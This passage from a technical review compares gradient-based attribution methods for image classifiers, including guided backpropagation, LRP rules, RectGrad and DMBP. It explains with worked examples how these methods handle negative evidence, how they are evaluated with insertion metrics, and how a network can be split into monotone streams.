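Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus designed DeconvNet to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they reason that feature maps are always positive after a ReLU, so their reconstructions should be positive too. As a side effect, DeconvNet can pass a positive signal through a unit that was off (third row of the table), which mixes ignored input with supporting evidence. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues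 introduced guided backpropagation, a variant of DeconvNet that also blocks the signal in this case.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives the inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback of both methods. They can also lose positive influence. Suppose a small network has one unit that detects a snout and another that detects whiskers but responds less when there is a leash:

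dog logit = ReLU(snout) − ReLU(whiskers − leash)

If the snout input is 3, the whiskers 2 and the leash 1, the dog logit is 3 − 1 = 2. Gradient times input gives 3 to the snout, −2 to the whiskers and 1 to the leash. The leash supports the dog class because it weakens a unit that lowers the dog logit. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal at that unit, so the whiskers, which oppose the class, and the leash, which supports it, both get zero, the same value as ignored input.

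A guided map can still contain negative numbers, because the last multiplication, by the first layer's weights, comes after the last ReLU. These numbers do not reliably mark opposing evidence.

### The z-plus rule of layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit itself, calls it relevance, and distributes it backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed to its input. If *z*_ij is the activation of lower unit *i* times the weight connecting it to upper unit *j*, the basic rule is

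*R*_i = Σ_j (*z*_ij / Σ_k *z*_kj) *R*_j

Ancona and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks this amounts to gradient times input, apart from a small term that prevents division by zero. The z-plus rule replaces every *z* with its positive part:

*R*_i = Σ_j (*z*_ij⁺ / Σ_k *z*_kj⁺) *R*_j

Some propagation rules keep only positive contributions. In hidden layers, this means keeping only the positive weights, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. The rule turns signed contributions into non-negative shares, so opposing evidence can't be distinguished from ignored input. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the same rule after ReLU layers and, as Ancona and colleagues point out, assumes that the input contains no negative evidence.

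In the leash example, the two units contribute 3 and −1 to the logit of 2. The z-plus rule drops the −1 and gives all the relevance to the first unit, so the map is 2 for the snout and zero for the whiskers and the leash. These entries add up to the logit, just like the true contributions of 3, −2 and 1, so a correct total does not show that a map has kept the opposing evidence.

### Why the map can stop depending on the class

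Under the z-plus rule, the shares in each layer form a matrix without negative entries, and the map is the product of these matrices applied to a vector that selects the class. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a product approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows, meaning a matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single column.

A network with two inputs, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, shows how this happens. The first layer computes *p* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) = 3 and *q* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) = 1. The second layer computes a dog logit of *p* + *q* = 4 and a cat logit of *p* − *q* = 2. Substituting the first layer into the second gives a dog logit of 2*a* and a cat logit of 2*b*, so near this input *b* does not affect the dog logit and *a* does not affect the cat logit.

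To find the z-plus map, take the second layer first. The dog logit receives 3 from *p* and 1 from *q*, which makes shares of 3/4 and 1/4. The cat logit receives 3 and −1, and the rule drops the −1, so *p* gets everything. In the first layer, *p* divides its relevance 2/3 to 1/3, and *q* gives all of its relevance to *a*. With one column for each unit that gives out relevance, the product is

```
| 2/3   1 |     | 3/4   1 |     | 3/4   2/3 |
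| 1/3   0 |  ×  | 1/4   0 |  =  | 1/4   1/3 |
```

The columns of the result are the dog map and the cat map. The cat map gives two thirds of the relevance to *a*, which has no effect on the cat logit. Stacking more copies of the same two layers makes the two maps almost identical:

| Layers | Share of *a* in the dog map | Share of *a* in the cat map |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 72.2% |
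| 6 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Correct at every depth | 100% | 0% |

Each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as the edges of a cone that narrows with every multiplication. Once the matrix has rank one, choosing another class only multiplies the whole map by a different number, which rescaling the map for display removes.

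With the basic LRP rule, which keeps the negative shares, the same two layers give

```
| 2/3    2 |     | 3/4    3/2 |     | 1   0 |
| 1/3   −1 |  ×  | 1/4   −1/2 |  =  | 0   1 |
```

Now the dog map contains only *a* and the cat map only *b*, as they should. With negative entries, one path can cancel another, so a new column can lie outside the cone of the old columns.

Negative numbers help prevent convergence only if they can mix with the positive ones. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference picture, tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed into the other. It was the only modified rule Sixt and colleagues tested that did not converge. When they removed this exchange, both chains converged, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. The LRP alpha-beta rule, which subtracts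 a weighted negative part, still converged at its most common setting.

The theorem requires the layer matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The identity matrix, for example, has no negative entries, but its columns are at right angles and multiplying by it changes nothing. Convolutions whose windows cover only one position never mix neighbouring positions, so their maps converge separately at each position. Real networks also have a finite number of layers.

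Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect in trained networks. They started two random relevance signals at the same layer, passed both down to lower layers, and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified rules reached at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for the z-plus rule was within a millionth of 1. A common compromise is to use the basic rule in the last dense layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutions. With this compromise in VGG-16, changing the class changed the brightness of each coarse region but not the fine detail within it.

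### The negative filtering account

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which clips the signal itself and still uses negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes an explanation for both kinds of method. It defines a negative filtering rule as one that removes terms from the ordinary backward step and thereby increases the inner product of the backward signal with the activations of the layer below. Guided backpropagation, the z-plus rule and RectGrad all meet this definition.

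In a single layer, a ReLU unit is active only if its weights have a positive inner product with the input, so the weight vectors of all active units lie within 90 degrees of the input. The ordinary gradient adds some of these vectors and subtracts others. A filtering rule leaves out the subtractions, so the sum points more closely towards the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that the resulting map is approximately the input image for a network with one hidden layer, many units and random weights that favour no direction. They also prove that, if a layer's weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a signal that matches the layer's activations produces a closer match to that layer's input than a random signal does, which supports extending the argument to deeper networks.

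They tested this on VGG-16 by replacing the ordinary backward rule in more and more layers, starting at the top. The cosine similarity between map and picture rose with each replacement, and it rose more with random weights than with trained ones. In the trained network, leaves and branches faded from the maps while the edges of a bird remained. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the higher layers, because the background does not activate their units.

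They conclude that these maps show the input information used in the decision, "rather than a score of the inputs". The claim that the maps don't score the inputs seems well supported. If a map approximates a picture whose pixel values have been centred on zero, a negative entry may mark a dark pixel rather than opposing evidence. The claim that the maps show the information used is less secure. A network with random weights also produces a map that resembles the picture, although it has learned nothing about the classes, so resemblance alone can't show which information a decision used. What a trained network leaves out, such as the branches, is better evidence of that.

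In both accounts, removing negative terms makes a map insensitive to the layers near the output. The rank-one account covers chains of non-negative matrices and explains why different classes end up with the same direction, but not why that direction looks like the picture. The filtering account explains the resemblance and also covers guided backpropagation. The two are compatible where both apply, since the shared direction could be one that resembles the picture.

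Zheng and colleagues read the rank-one account as implying that changes to the top layers should not matter, whereas their own account implies that a change matters if it disrupts the alignment. Replacing weights with random numbers left the maps largely intact. When they instead set most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the input units in the linear layer, the maps lost much of their content. These results support their account but are only weak evidence against the rank-one account, because removing almost all the weights can create the zero columns and right angles that the rank-one theorem excludes.

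### RectGrad and noise in signed maps

One reason for this filtering is that plain gradient maps look noisy, with strong values scattered over the background. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that irrelevant features cause this noise by producing positive values inside the network, which pass through the ReLUs. The gradient then flows back through the same units to unimportant pixels.

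Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with random noise and trained a network on the altered pictures. The gradient maps were not zero in that corner, although it carried no information about the class. They call such maps untruthful. This criticism is fair only if a map is supposed to show which input is informative, because the network did not ignore the corner.

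In a second experiment on 100 pictures, they blanked out activations inside the network and measured the target's logit minus the largest other logit. Blanking out the object's activations changed this margin more than blanking out the background's, even though the network seemed to pass on both kinds of feature about equally often. This better supports the idea that some of the noise comes from features with little effect on the decision.

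Their remedy, RectGrad, lets the backward signal through a unit only if the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold:

*R*′ = *R* if *aR* > τ, otherwise 0

Here *a* is the unit's activation, and τ is set separately in each layer so that only a chosen percentage of units pass. With τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative results set to zero. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, blocking 80% to 90% of units left the butterfly and some of the surrounding flowers and grass in the map, while blocking more than 95% left mainly the spots on its wings. A high threshold therefore removes opposing evidence and also makes weak supporting evidence indistinguishable from ignored input.

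Kim and colleagues considered using absolute values in the threshold and rejected them. Their example is

*f* = *a*₁ + 10*a*₂ − 100*a*₃ + 1000*a*₄

with the inputs 3, 2, 1 and 0. The contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. A rule based on size would keep *a*₃, which lowers the score the most, while RectGrad keeps *a*₂, which raises it the most. They argue that a classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, so the important units are those that raise it. This is a good reason to rank *a*₂ first in a map of support. It is a poor reason to show −100 as zero.

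### The case for dropping the sign

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, argue the opposite, that the size of a negative gradient is itself informative. They add random noise to a picture several times, compute the gradient for each copy, and average the absolute values. If a pixel's derivative is 2 in one copy and −2 in another, the ordinary average is 0 and theirs is 2. They then multiply this average by a guide:

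guide = 1 if the variance is at or above the *p*-th percentile, otherwise the variance itself

The variance measures how much a pixel's gradient differs between copies. Pixels with a highly variable gradient keep their full value, and the guide is meant to reduce the rest. The finished map has no signs, so it merges supporting and opposing evidence.

They also changed five existing methods to use only positive gradients, only negative gradients or absolute values, and compared each version with the original. The insertion score measures the network's confidence as the highest-scored pixels are added to a blank picture, and the deletion score measures it as these pixels are removed from the full picture. The table shows the average ratio of each version's score to the original method's score on photographs of objects (ImageNet-S), skin lesions (ISIC) and scenes (Places365).

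| Test | Positive only | Negative only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, objects (higher is better) | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Insertion, skin lesions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Insertion, scenes | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Deletion, objects (lower is better) | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Deletion, skin lesions | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Deletion, scenes | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

Using only negative gradients reduced the insertion score by only 2%, so these gradients help locate the object. Absolute values did best on insertion, but positive gradients did best on deletion in all three collections. The averages also combine integrated gradients, where the sign is that of a contribution, with methods that average plain gradients, where it is only the sign of a slope.

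Unsigned maps are best suited to locating objects. Simonyan and colleagues used absolute gradients to draw boxes around objects without training on any boxes. Their top-five error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for that year's competition winner, which trained on boxes. Selvaraju and colleagues tried several versions of Grad-CAM on a similar task. The ordinary version had an error of 59.65%, which rose to 74.98% without the ReLU and fell to 58.19% with absolute gradients.

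They caution that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so this test can't show how well a map separates classes. To test that, they chose pictures with exactly two kinds of object and asked people which of the two a map was explaining. Viewers of guided backpropagation maps were right 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Multiplying these maps by Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61%. Grad-CAM also discards the sign, but only after using signed gradients to weigh the feature maps for and against the class.

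## Learning a split into positive, negative and nuisance parts

RectGrad, guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule treat every network and every picture alike. Another approach is to learn the backward rule separately for each picture, by adjusting the backward signal until the resulting map meets a stated goal. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, did this with a method called LPR. It adjusts the backward signal at each unit with learned numbers and multiplies the resulting gradient by the picture. From this map it makes two altered pictures, one with the supporting pixels dimmed and one with the opposing pixels dimmed, and runs the network on both. The score of the original picture cancels out of the loss, which leaves

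loss = *F*(supporting pixels dimmed) − *F*(opposing pixels dimmed) + λ × (amount of dimming)

where *F* is the target's score. LPR therefore looks for pixels whose removal lowers the score and other pixels whose removal raises it, and the last term stops it from dimming everything. This takes about three seconds per picture on VGG-16.

Ruiz and colleagues' disentangled masked backpropagation (DMBP) also learns from scratch for each image, but it never runs the network on an altered image. It divides the network's units between two backward passes, one meant to collect supporting evidence and the other opposing evidence.

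### Two backward passes with opposite masks

Written out for one picture and without biases, the chain of matrix multiplications in a ReLU network is

*y* = *w*ᵀ Ŵ_L … Ŵ₂ Ŵ₁ *x*

Here *y* is the logit, *x* is the picture and *w* contains the output weights. Ŵ_l contains the weights of layer *l*, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Multiplying out the matrices turns the logit into a sum over paths. Each path starts at one input number, passes through one unit in every layer, and contributes the product of that number and all the weights along the path.

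DMBP gives every unit a mask σ between 0 and 1. The first backward pass multiplies the signal at each unit by σ, and the second multiplies it by 1 − σ. With the masks of layer *l* on the diagonal of a matrix Σ_l, the two passes give

*y*⁺ = *w*ᵀ Σ_L Ŵ_L … Σ₁ Ŵ₁ *x*

*y*⁻ = *w*ᵀ (I − Σ_L) Ŵ_L … (I − Σ₁) Ŵ₁ *x*

The nuisance term is whatever remains of the logit:

*y*~ = *y* − *y*⁺ − *y*⁻

Nothing in these formulas makes *y*⁺ positive or *y*⁻ negative. That is the job of the loss, which DMBP minimises by adjusting the masks:

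loss = *y*⁻ − *y*⁺ + |*y*~|

Substituting the definition of *y*~ gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

loss = max(*y* − 2*y*⁺, 2*y*⁻ − *y*)

When the nuisance term is positive, the first entry is larger, and only raising *y*⁺ reduces the loss. When the nuisance term is negative, only lowering *y*⁻ reduces the loss. The optimisation therefore tends to push the nuisance term towards zero in both cases.

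The finished map adds the two masked gradients, each multiplied by the picture pixel by pixel, and leaves out the nuisance term:

map = ∇⁺*F* ⊙ *x* + ∇⁻*F* ⊙ *x*

Both passes can contribute to a pixel's value, and the pixel takes the sign of their sum. The first pass can also give individual pixels negative values, because the loss only requires the total to be large.

### Convolutions, biases and cost

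A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, but DMBP has a separate mask for each filter at each position. A fur detector can therefore belong to the first pass where it responds to the dog and to the second where it responds to the cat. For VGG-16 and a 224 by 224 pixel image, DMBP has about 13.5 million masks. All are fitted to a single loss value, so many quite different settings may give almost the same loss.

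Each pass also multiplies every bias by the gradient with respect to it and adds the product to *y*⁺ or *y*⁻, but the finished map leaves these products out. If a bias contributes 5 through the first pass, *y*⁺ rises by 5, but the map doesn't attribute that increase to any pixel. The map's entries therefore add up to the logit minus both the nuisance term and the biases' share of the two passes. This probably matters more for ResNet-50, whose batch normalisation layers act as additional biases.

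Ruiz and colleagues found that random starting values for the masks sometimes gave poor results, so they set the values by working backwards from the last layer with both signals. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a unit adds to a pass's total when the signal arriving there is positive. The mask starts at 0.88 if both signals are positive, at 0.12 if both are negative, and at 0.5 if they disagree. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks for 200 steps, which takes about 20 seconds per picture on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. The 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet would take one card about eleven and a half days.

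### What the nuisance term contains

Each layer's matrix is the sum of a masked part and its complement, so a product over *L* layers expands into 2^*L* terms. The term that uses the masks in every layer is *y*⁺, and the one that uses the complements in every layer is *y*⁻. The remaining terms mix the two and together make up the nuisance term. There are two mixed terms in a network with two masked layers and 32,766 in VGG-16, which has 15 layers of ReLU units. Ruiz and colleagues describe the nuisance term as the features that have no effect on the output, which differs from its definition in the formulas.

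A network with a single masked layer has no mixed terms, so the two passes add up to the ordinary gradient whatever the masks are, and DMBP produces the same map as gradient times input. In a deeper network, the two maps differ only because DMBP leaves out the mixed terms.

Whether the mixed terms deserve to be left out is a separate matter. Ruiz and colleagues don't work through an example by hand, but their equations determine the answer in any small network. Suppose input 1 feeds unit *a*, input 2 feeds unit *b*, and both units feed *c* and *d* in the second layer. The four paths contribute:

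| | Through *c* | Through *d* | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, through *a* | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Input 2, through *b* | −3 | −2 | −5 |

The logit is 4. (One network that behaves like this computes ReLU(6*a* − 3*b*) + ReLU(3*a* − 2*b*), with both inputs at 1.)

If every mask is either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible settings, and the best one keeps *a* and *c* in the first pass and leaves *b* and *d* to the second. The positive part is then 6 and the negative part is −2. The mixed paths, *a* to *d* and *b* to *c*, contribute 3 and −3, so the nuisance term is 0 and the loss is −8. Keeping *d* as well would raise the positive part to 9, but it would also change the negative part to 0 and the nuisance term to −5, which would raise the loss to −4. Masks between 0 and 1 can't bring the loss below −8 in this example.

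The DMBP map is therefore (6, −2), while gradient times input gives (9, −5). Both add up to the logit. Setting input 2 to zero raises the logit from 4 to 9, which agrees with the −5. Setting input 1 to zero switches off both second-layer units and lowers the logit by 4, which matches neither map. The nuisance term is zero even though the DMBP map leaves out 3 from input 1 and −3 from input 2, both of which the model uses. The loss penalises only the absolute value of the total, so it does not penalise contributions that cancel.

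This can make a used input disappear from the map. If a third input contributes 0.4 through *d* only and a fourth contributes −0.4 through *c* only, each with its own first-layer unit, the best masks put both contributions on mixed paths, where they cancel. The map then gives both inputs exactly zero, although changing either one would change the logit.

The split also depends on how the network is layered. The earlier leash example, ReLU(snout) − ReLU(whiskers − leash) with inputs 3, 2 and 1, has one layer of ReLUs, so DMBP gives the correct contributions of 3, −2 and 1. Guided backpropagation dropped both the whiskers and the leash. Adding a first layer with one ReLU per input doesn't change the logit, because the inputs are all positive, but the best masks then give 3, −1.33 and 0.33. The signs are still correct, though two thirds of the leash's contribution now goes to mixed paths.

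The opposite error is also possible. A pixel with one path that contributes 2 and another that contributes −2 has a gradient of zero, so the logit doesn't respond to small changes in it. If the first path runs only through units in the first pass and the second path is mixed, the map still gives the pixel a score of 2. These examples show that neither a small nuisance term nor a zero in the map proves that the model ignored something, but they don't show how often such errors happen in a trained network.

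### The insertion metric and its complementary version

Ruiz and colleagues judged their maps mainly by insertion, a metric that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE* along with its reverse, deletion. Sarpong and Commey call the two a standard evaluation tool. Insertion restores the highest-scored pixels first, as in Huang and Liu's tests, but here it starts from a blurred copy of the picture instead of a blank one. The metric is the area under the curve of the target's probability against the share of pixels restored, so a map scores well if the first pixels restored raise the probability quickly.

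Suppose the probability is 0.1 for the blurred picture and 0.9 for the sharp one. If the points are joined with straight lines, a map scores 0.60 when restoring half of the pixels raises the probability to 0.7, and 0.35 when it raises the probability only to 0.2.

On a plain canvas, the network might classify an oval group of restored pixels as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues found this problem less severe when they started from a blurred image, which creates fewer sharp edges. They explained the network's top predicted class, while Ruiz and colleagues explained the classes in the dataset's labels, which is harder because the network may give a correct label a low probability.

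The insertion metric depends mostly on a map's highest scores, so Ruiz and colleagues added a metric for the lowest. Their complementary insertion metric restores pixels from the lowest score to the highest and measures the probability of the other classes labelled in the picture. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" does well if restoring its lowest-scored pixels quickly raises the probability of "cat". The metric needs pictures with more than one label, so they could compute it on PASCAL VOC but not on ImageNet.

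### What each part of the loss adds

Ruiz and colleagues ran DMBP with three versions of the loss to see which parts mattered, and compared the results with gradient times input. The first version only maximises *y*⁺, the second also minimises *y*⁻, and the third is the full loss. For ImageNet they used a subset of 5,000 pictures. Higher values are better in every row.

| Data and network | Metric | Gradient times input | Positive only | Positive and negative | Full loss |
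|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG-16 | Insertion | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | Complementary | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | Complementary | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Insertion | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain in insertion score comes from the positive-only loss, which raises the score by between 0.13 and 0.28. Switching from that to the full loss adds at most 0.07, and on VOC with VGG-16 it lowers the score by 0.05. So learning the masks matters much more than separating three factors for finding the pixels that support a class.

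The negative term improves the score on the complementary metric. The positive-only loss did no better on this metric than gradient times input, and on VGG-16 it did worse. In the two-layer example, maximising *y*⁺ alone keeps *a*, *c* and *d* in the first pass and gives the map (9, 0), so the opposing input looks ignored. Adding the negative term would not change the best masks in this example, but it tripled the complementary score on VOC with VGG-16, so the example does not fully represent trained networks.

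The nuisance penalty raised insertion by 0.02 to 0.06 in all four comparisons with the two-part loss, and it left the complementary score unchanged or slightly lower. Ruiz and colleagues take this to show that removing non-discriminative factors is important. The result is good evidence that the penalty improves the ranking of the supporting pixels, but it is little evidence about whether the contributions left out were irrelevant, because the penalty also changes which paths go into the other two parts.

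### The comparison with eleven other methods

The main benchmark compares DMBP with eleven methods, seven of which appear below. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the picture, and FullGrad adds the contributions of the biases. RISE multiplies the picture by many random masks and scores each pixel by the average probability of the target class over the masks that leave it visible.

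| Method | VOC VGG-16, insertion | VOC VGG-16, compl. | VOC ResNet-50, insertion | VOC ResNet-50, compl. | ImageNet VGG-16, insertion | ImageNet ResNet-50, insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
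| LPR | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| DMBP | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The other four averaged between 0.22 (a blurred version of integrated gradients) and 0.34 (guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM).

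DMBP has the highest average and the best score in five of the six columns. Its lead in insertion is clear on VOC with ResNet-50 but small on VOC with VGG-16, where SmoothGrad is within 0.02. In two of the other columns it leads by 0.01, and the published tables give no margins of error. The LPR figures are also somewhat uncertain, because Ruiz and colleagues found no public code for it and wrote their own version.

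On ImageNet with VGG-16, DMBP loses to Grad-CAM by 0.07 and to FullGrad by a small margin. The metric may partly explain this. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion favours spread-out maps because they restore more secondary information early on, and its own method scored better on insertion with a coarser grid. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because they are enlarged from a small grid of positions. Smoothness seems to help elsewhere too. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that smoothing alone made some methods' maps much better at locating objects, though the effect differed between architectures.

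This is at best a partial explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* started its insertion runs from a black picture, not a blurred one. On VOC, Grad-CAM's equally coarse maps of a VGG-16 lost to DMBP by 0.22. Ruiz and colleagues answer that coarse maps can't show the edges and textures that a network may rely on. That is a fair reason to want a finer map, but the insertion metric doesn't measure whether a map shows such detail.

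### Evidence for a cat as evidence against a dog

Ruiz and colleagues support DMBP's negative scores with the complementary metric, which measures whether the lowest-scored pixels in the dog map raise the probability of "cat". They conclude from such a rise that these pixels are evidence against "dog". That conclusion does not follow, and there is a particular reason to doubt it for the networks in this test.

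Under softmax, whiskers that raise only the cat logit also lower the dog's probability. But the VOC networks came from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), which trained the output layer of VGG-16 and other networks with a multi-label loss. This loss treats each class separately as present or absent, because a VOC photograph can contain both a dog and a cat. A cat's face can then raise the cat's probability to nearly one without changing the dog's logit or probability.

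The metric can score an incorrect map above a correct one. Suppose the dog logit is 2 × snout, the cat logit is 3 × whiskers, and the sky affects neither. The correct dog map gives zero to both the whiskers and the sky, because neither affects the dog logit. If a map wrongly gives the whiskers −2, they are restored first, which immediately raises the cat's probability. That map gets a better complementary score than the correct map, in which the whiskers are tied with the sky.

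The error can be larger if the same pixels support both classes. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of two birds that a ResNet-50 labelled "bird" with a probability of 100% and "person" with 39%. Most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left. Zhang and colleagues found that a network focused on the faucet for the class "sink", since the two usually occur together. Similarly, a network might well count a rider as evidence for a horse. A correct map for "horse" would then give the rider a high score, so the rider would be restored late and the complementary metric would penalise the map.

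RISE's results also show that a good complementary score doesn't prove that a map's negative signs are in the right places. RISE scores are averages of probabilities, so its maps never contain negative numbers. RISE still got a complementary score of 0.21 on VOC with ResNet-50, almost the same as DMBP's 0.22. This is plausible because a pixel whose RISE score is below the average over all masks does tend to lower the target's probability when it is visible.

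To test those signs directly, one would remove the negatively scored pixels from the full picture and check whether the target class's logit rises. Ancona and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, and Yang and colleagues built a version of it into the loss of LPR. The result would still depend on what replaces the removed pixels, but the test would at least measure the class that the map is supposed to explain.

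### Ignored input in the experiments

Both metrics use only the order of the scores, so neither tests whether the network ignores the pixels that DMBP leaves white. Adding 1 to every score in a map would turn ignored input into supporting evidence without changing either result, and the maps (6, −2) and (9, −5) from the two-layer example would get the same result. Pixels with scores near zero usually fall in the middle of the order, where they have little effect on whether the curve rises early.

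A suitable test would change only the pixels scored near zero and compare how far the logit moves with how far it moves when the same number of randomly chosen pixels are changed. Ruiz and colleagues report no such test. They show that replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers changes the maps almost completely, but a map can depend on the weights and still have zeros at the wrong pixels.

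DMBP users can also check what the nuisance term contains by subtracting the finished map from gradient times input. This gives a map of the nuisance term and takes only one ordinary backward pass. In the two-layer example, the map would be (3, −3), showing that the total of zero comes from two entries that cancel. If the nuisance map of a real photograph had large entries on the dog, the nuisance term would contain more than background.

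Ruiz and colleagues presented DMBP at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2021. Later work that uses or independently tests it is hard to find, so almost all the evidence for it comes from the original paper.

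## Splitting a network by fixed rules

DMBP has to fit millions of masks to every new picture. A fixed rule treats every picture the same way and needs much less computation, and some fixed rules still separate supporting from opposing contributions. One approach splits the network into two, and others split the relevance at each unit or patch.

### Two networks whose difference is the original

Let *a* be the sum of everything that pushes a ReLU unit up and *b* the size of everything that pushes it down. The unit computes

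ReLU(*a* − *b*) = max(*a* − *b*, 0) = max(*a*, *b*) − *b*

The last step adds *b* to both options inside the maximum and subtracts it again outside. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the unit outputs 0, but the two terms on the right are both 5. The pair of fives shows that something pushed the unit down by 5, which the zero does not. (It has no trace of the 3.)

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, apply this identity to every unit of a trained network *f* and get two networks, *g* and *h*, with *f* = *g* − *h*. They write each weight matrix as *W* = *W*⁺ − *W*⁻, where neither part has negative entries, and each activation as a difference *a*⁺ − *a*⁻. A layer then computes

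*z*⁺ = *W*⁺*a*⁺ + *W*⁻*a*⁻

*z*⁻ = *W*⁻*a*⁺ + *W*⁺*a*⁻

and passes on max(*z*⁺, *z*⁻) as its new *a*⁺ and *z*⁻ as its new *a*⁻. A negative weight no longer subtracts anything. It moves the signal to the other stream, and the only subtraction comes at the very end. Since both streams only add with non-negative weights and take maxima, raising one of their inputs can never lower their output, which makes them monotone. They are also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

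In the earlier leash example, the dog logit was ReLU(snout) − ReLU(whiskers − leash), with inputs 3, 2 and 1. If all the inputs enter through *a*⁺, the split gives

*g* = snout + leash = 4

*h* = max(whiskers, leash) = 2

The difference is 2, the correct logit, and each piece of evidence is in the correct stream. But the second unit is off when whiskers are at 1 and the leash is at 2. Then *g* is 5 and *h* is 2, and the leash contributes 2 to each. Removing the leash would lower the logit from 3 to 2. This effect of 1 matches neither the leash's contribution to either stream nor the difference between its two contributions, which is 0.

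### Why neither stream is "the" evidence

The same function *k* can be added to both streams without changing the network:

*f* = (*g* + *k*) − (*h* + *k*)

Adding the same monotone, convex function *k* to both streams keeps them monotone and convex. For example, the linear dog classifier 2*a* − *b* splits into *g* = 2*a* and *h* = *b*, but also into 2*a* + 10*c* and *b* + 10*c*, where *c* is the brightness of the sky. Both new streams depend heavily on the sky, which the classifier ignores. A shift common to all logits causes the same problem.

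One possible rule is to choose the simplest split. *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich, 2024) studies how to split a function into convex parts with the fewest linear pieces. No known finite procedure always finds them. If one fixes in advance where the pieces may meet, the possible splits form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and every smallest split is at one of its corners. For some functions, including those computed by ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the smallest split is unique.

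Even then, the amounts in the two streams can vary, because adding the same linear function to both parts creates no new pieces. ReLU(*a* − *b*) is already convex, so ReLU(*a* − *b*) − 0 is a valid split into convex parts. Like max(*a*, *b*) − *b*, it has two pieces in the first part and one in the second. At *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the streams carry 0 and 0 in the first split and 5 and 5 in the second. Requiring monotone parts excludes the first split, since ReLU(*a* − *b*) falls as *b* rises, but it still allows adding *a* to both parts of the second. A map of one stream therefore depends partly on the choice of split, while the network determines only the difference between the streams.

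### Stabilising the two streams

Without subtraction, the numbers grow from layer to layer. In the late layers of VGG-16, Zimmermann and Loho saw activations of around 10¹⁸ and rounding errors of around 10⁹. The streams can be adjusted to counter this, because adding the same constant to both leaves their difference unchanged. In their main experiments, Zimmermann and Loho multiply a layer's activations by 0.1 whenever any of them exceeds 10 in magnitude, then shift each pair so that its difference matches the original network's activation.

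The gradients grow as well. Each activation pair has two slopes in *g*, one for *a*⁺ and one for *a*⁻. At every layer, Zimmermann and Loho subtract the same amount from both:

shift = α × (slope for *a*⁺ + slope for *a*⁻)

With α = 0 this leaves the raw gradient of the split network, and with α = 0.5 only a multiple of the original network's gradient remains. For values in between, they derive formulas that reduce to

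slope of *g* = ½(∇*f* − *S*)

slope of *h* = −½(∇*f* + *S*)

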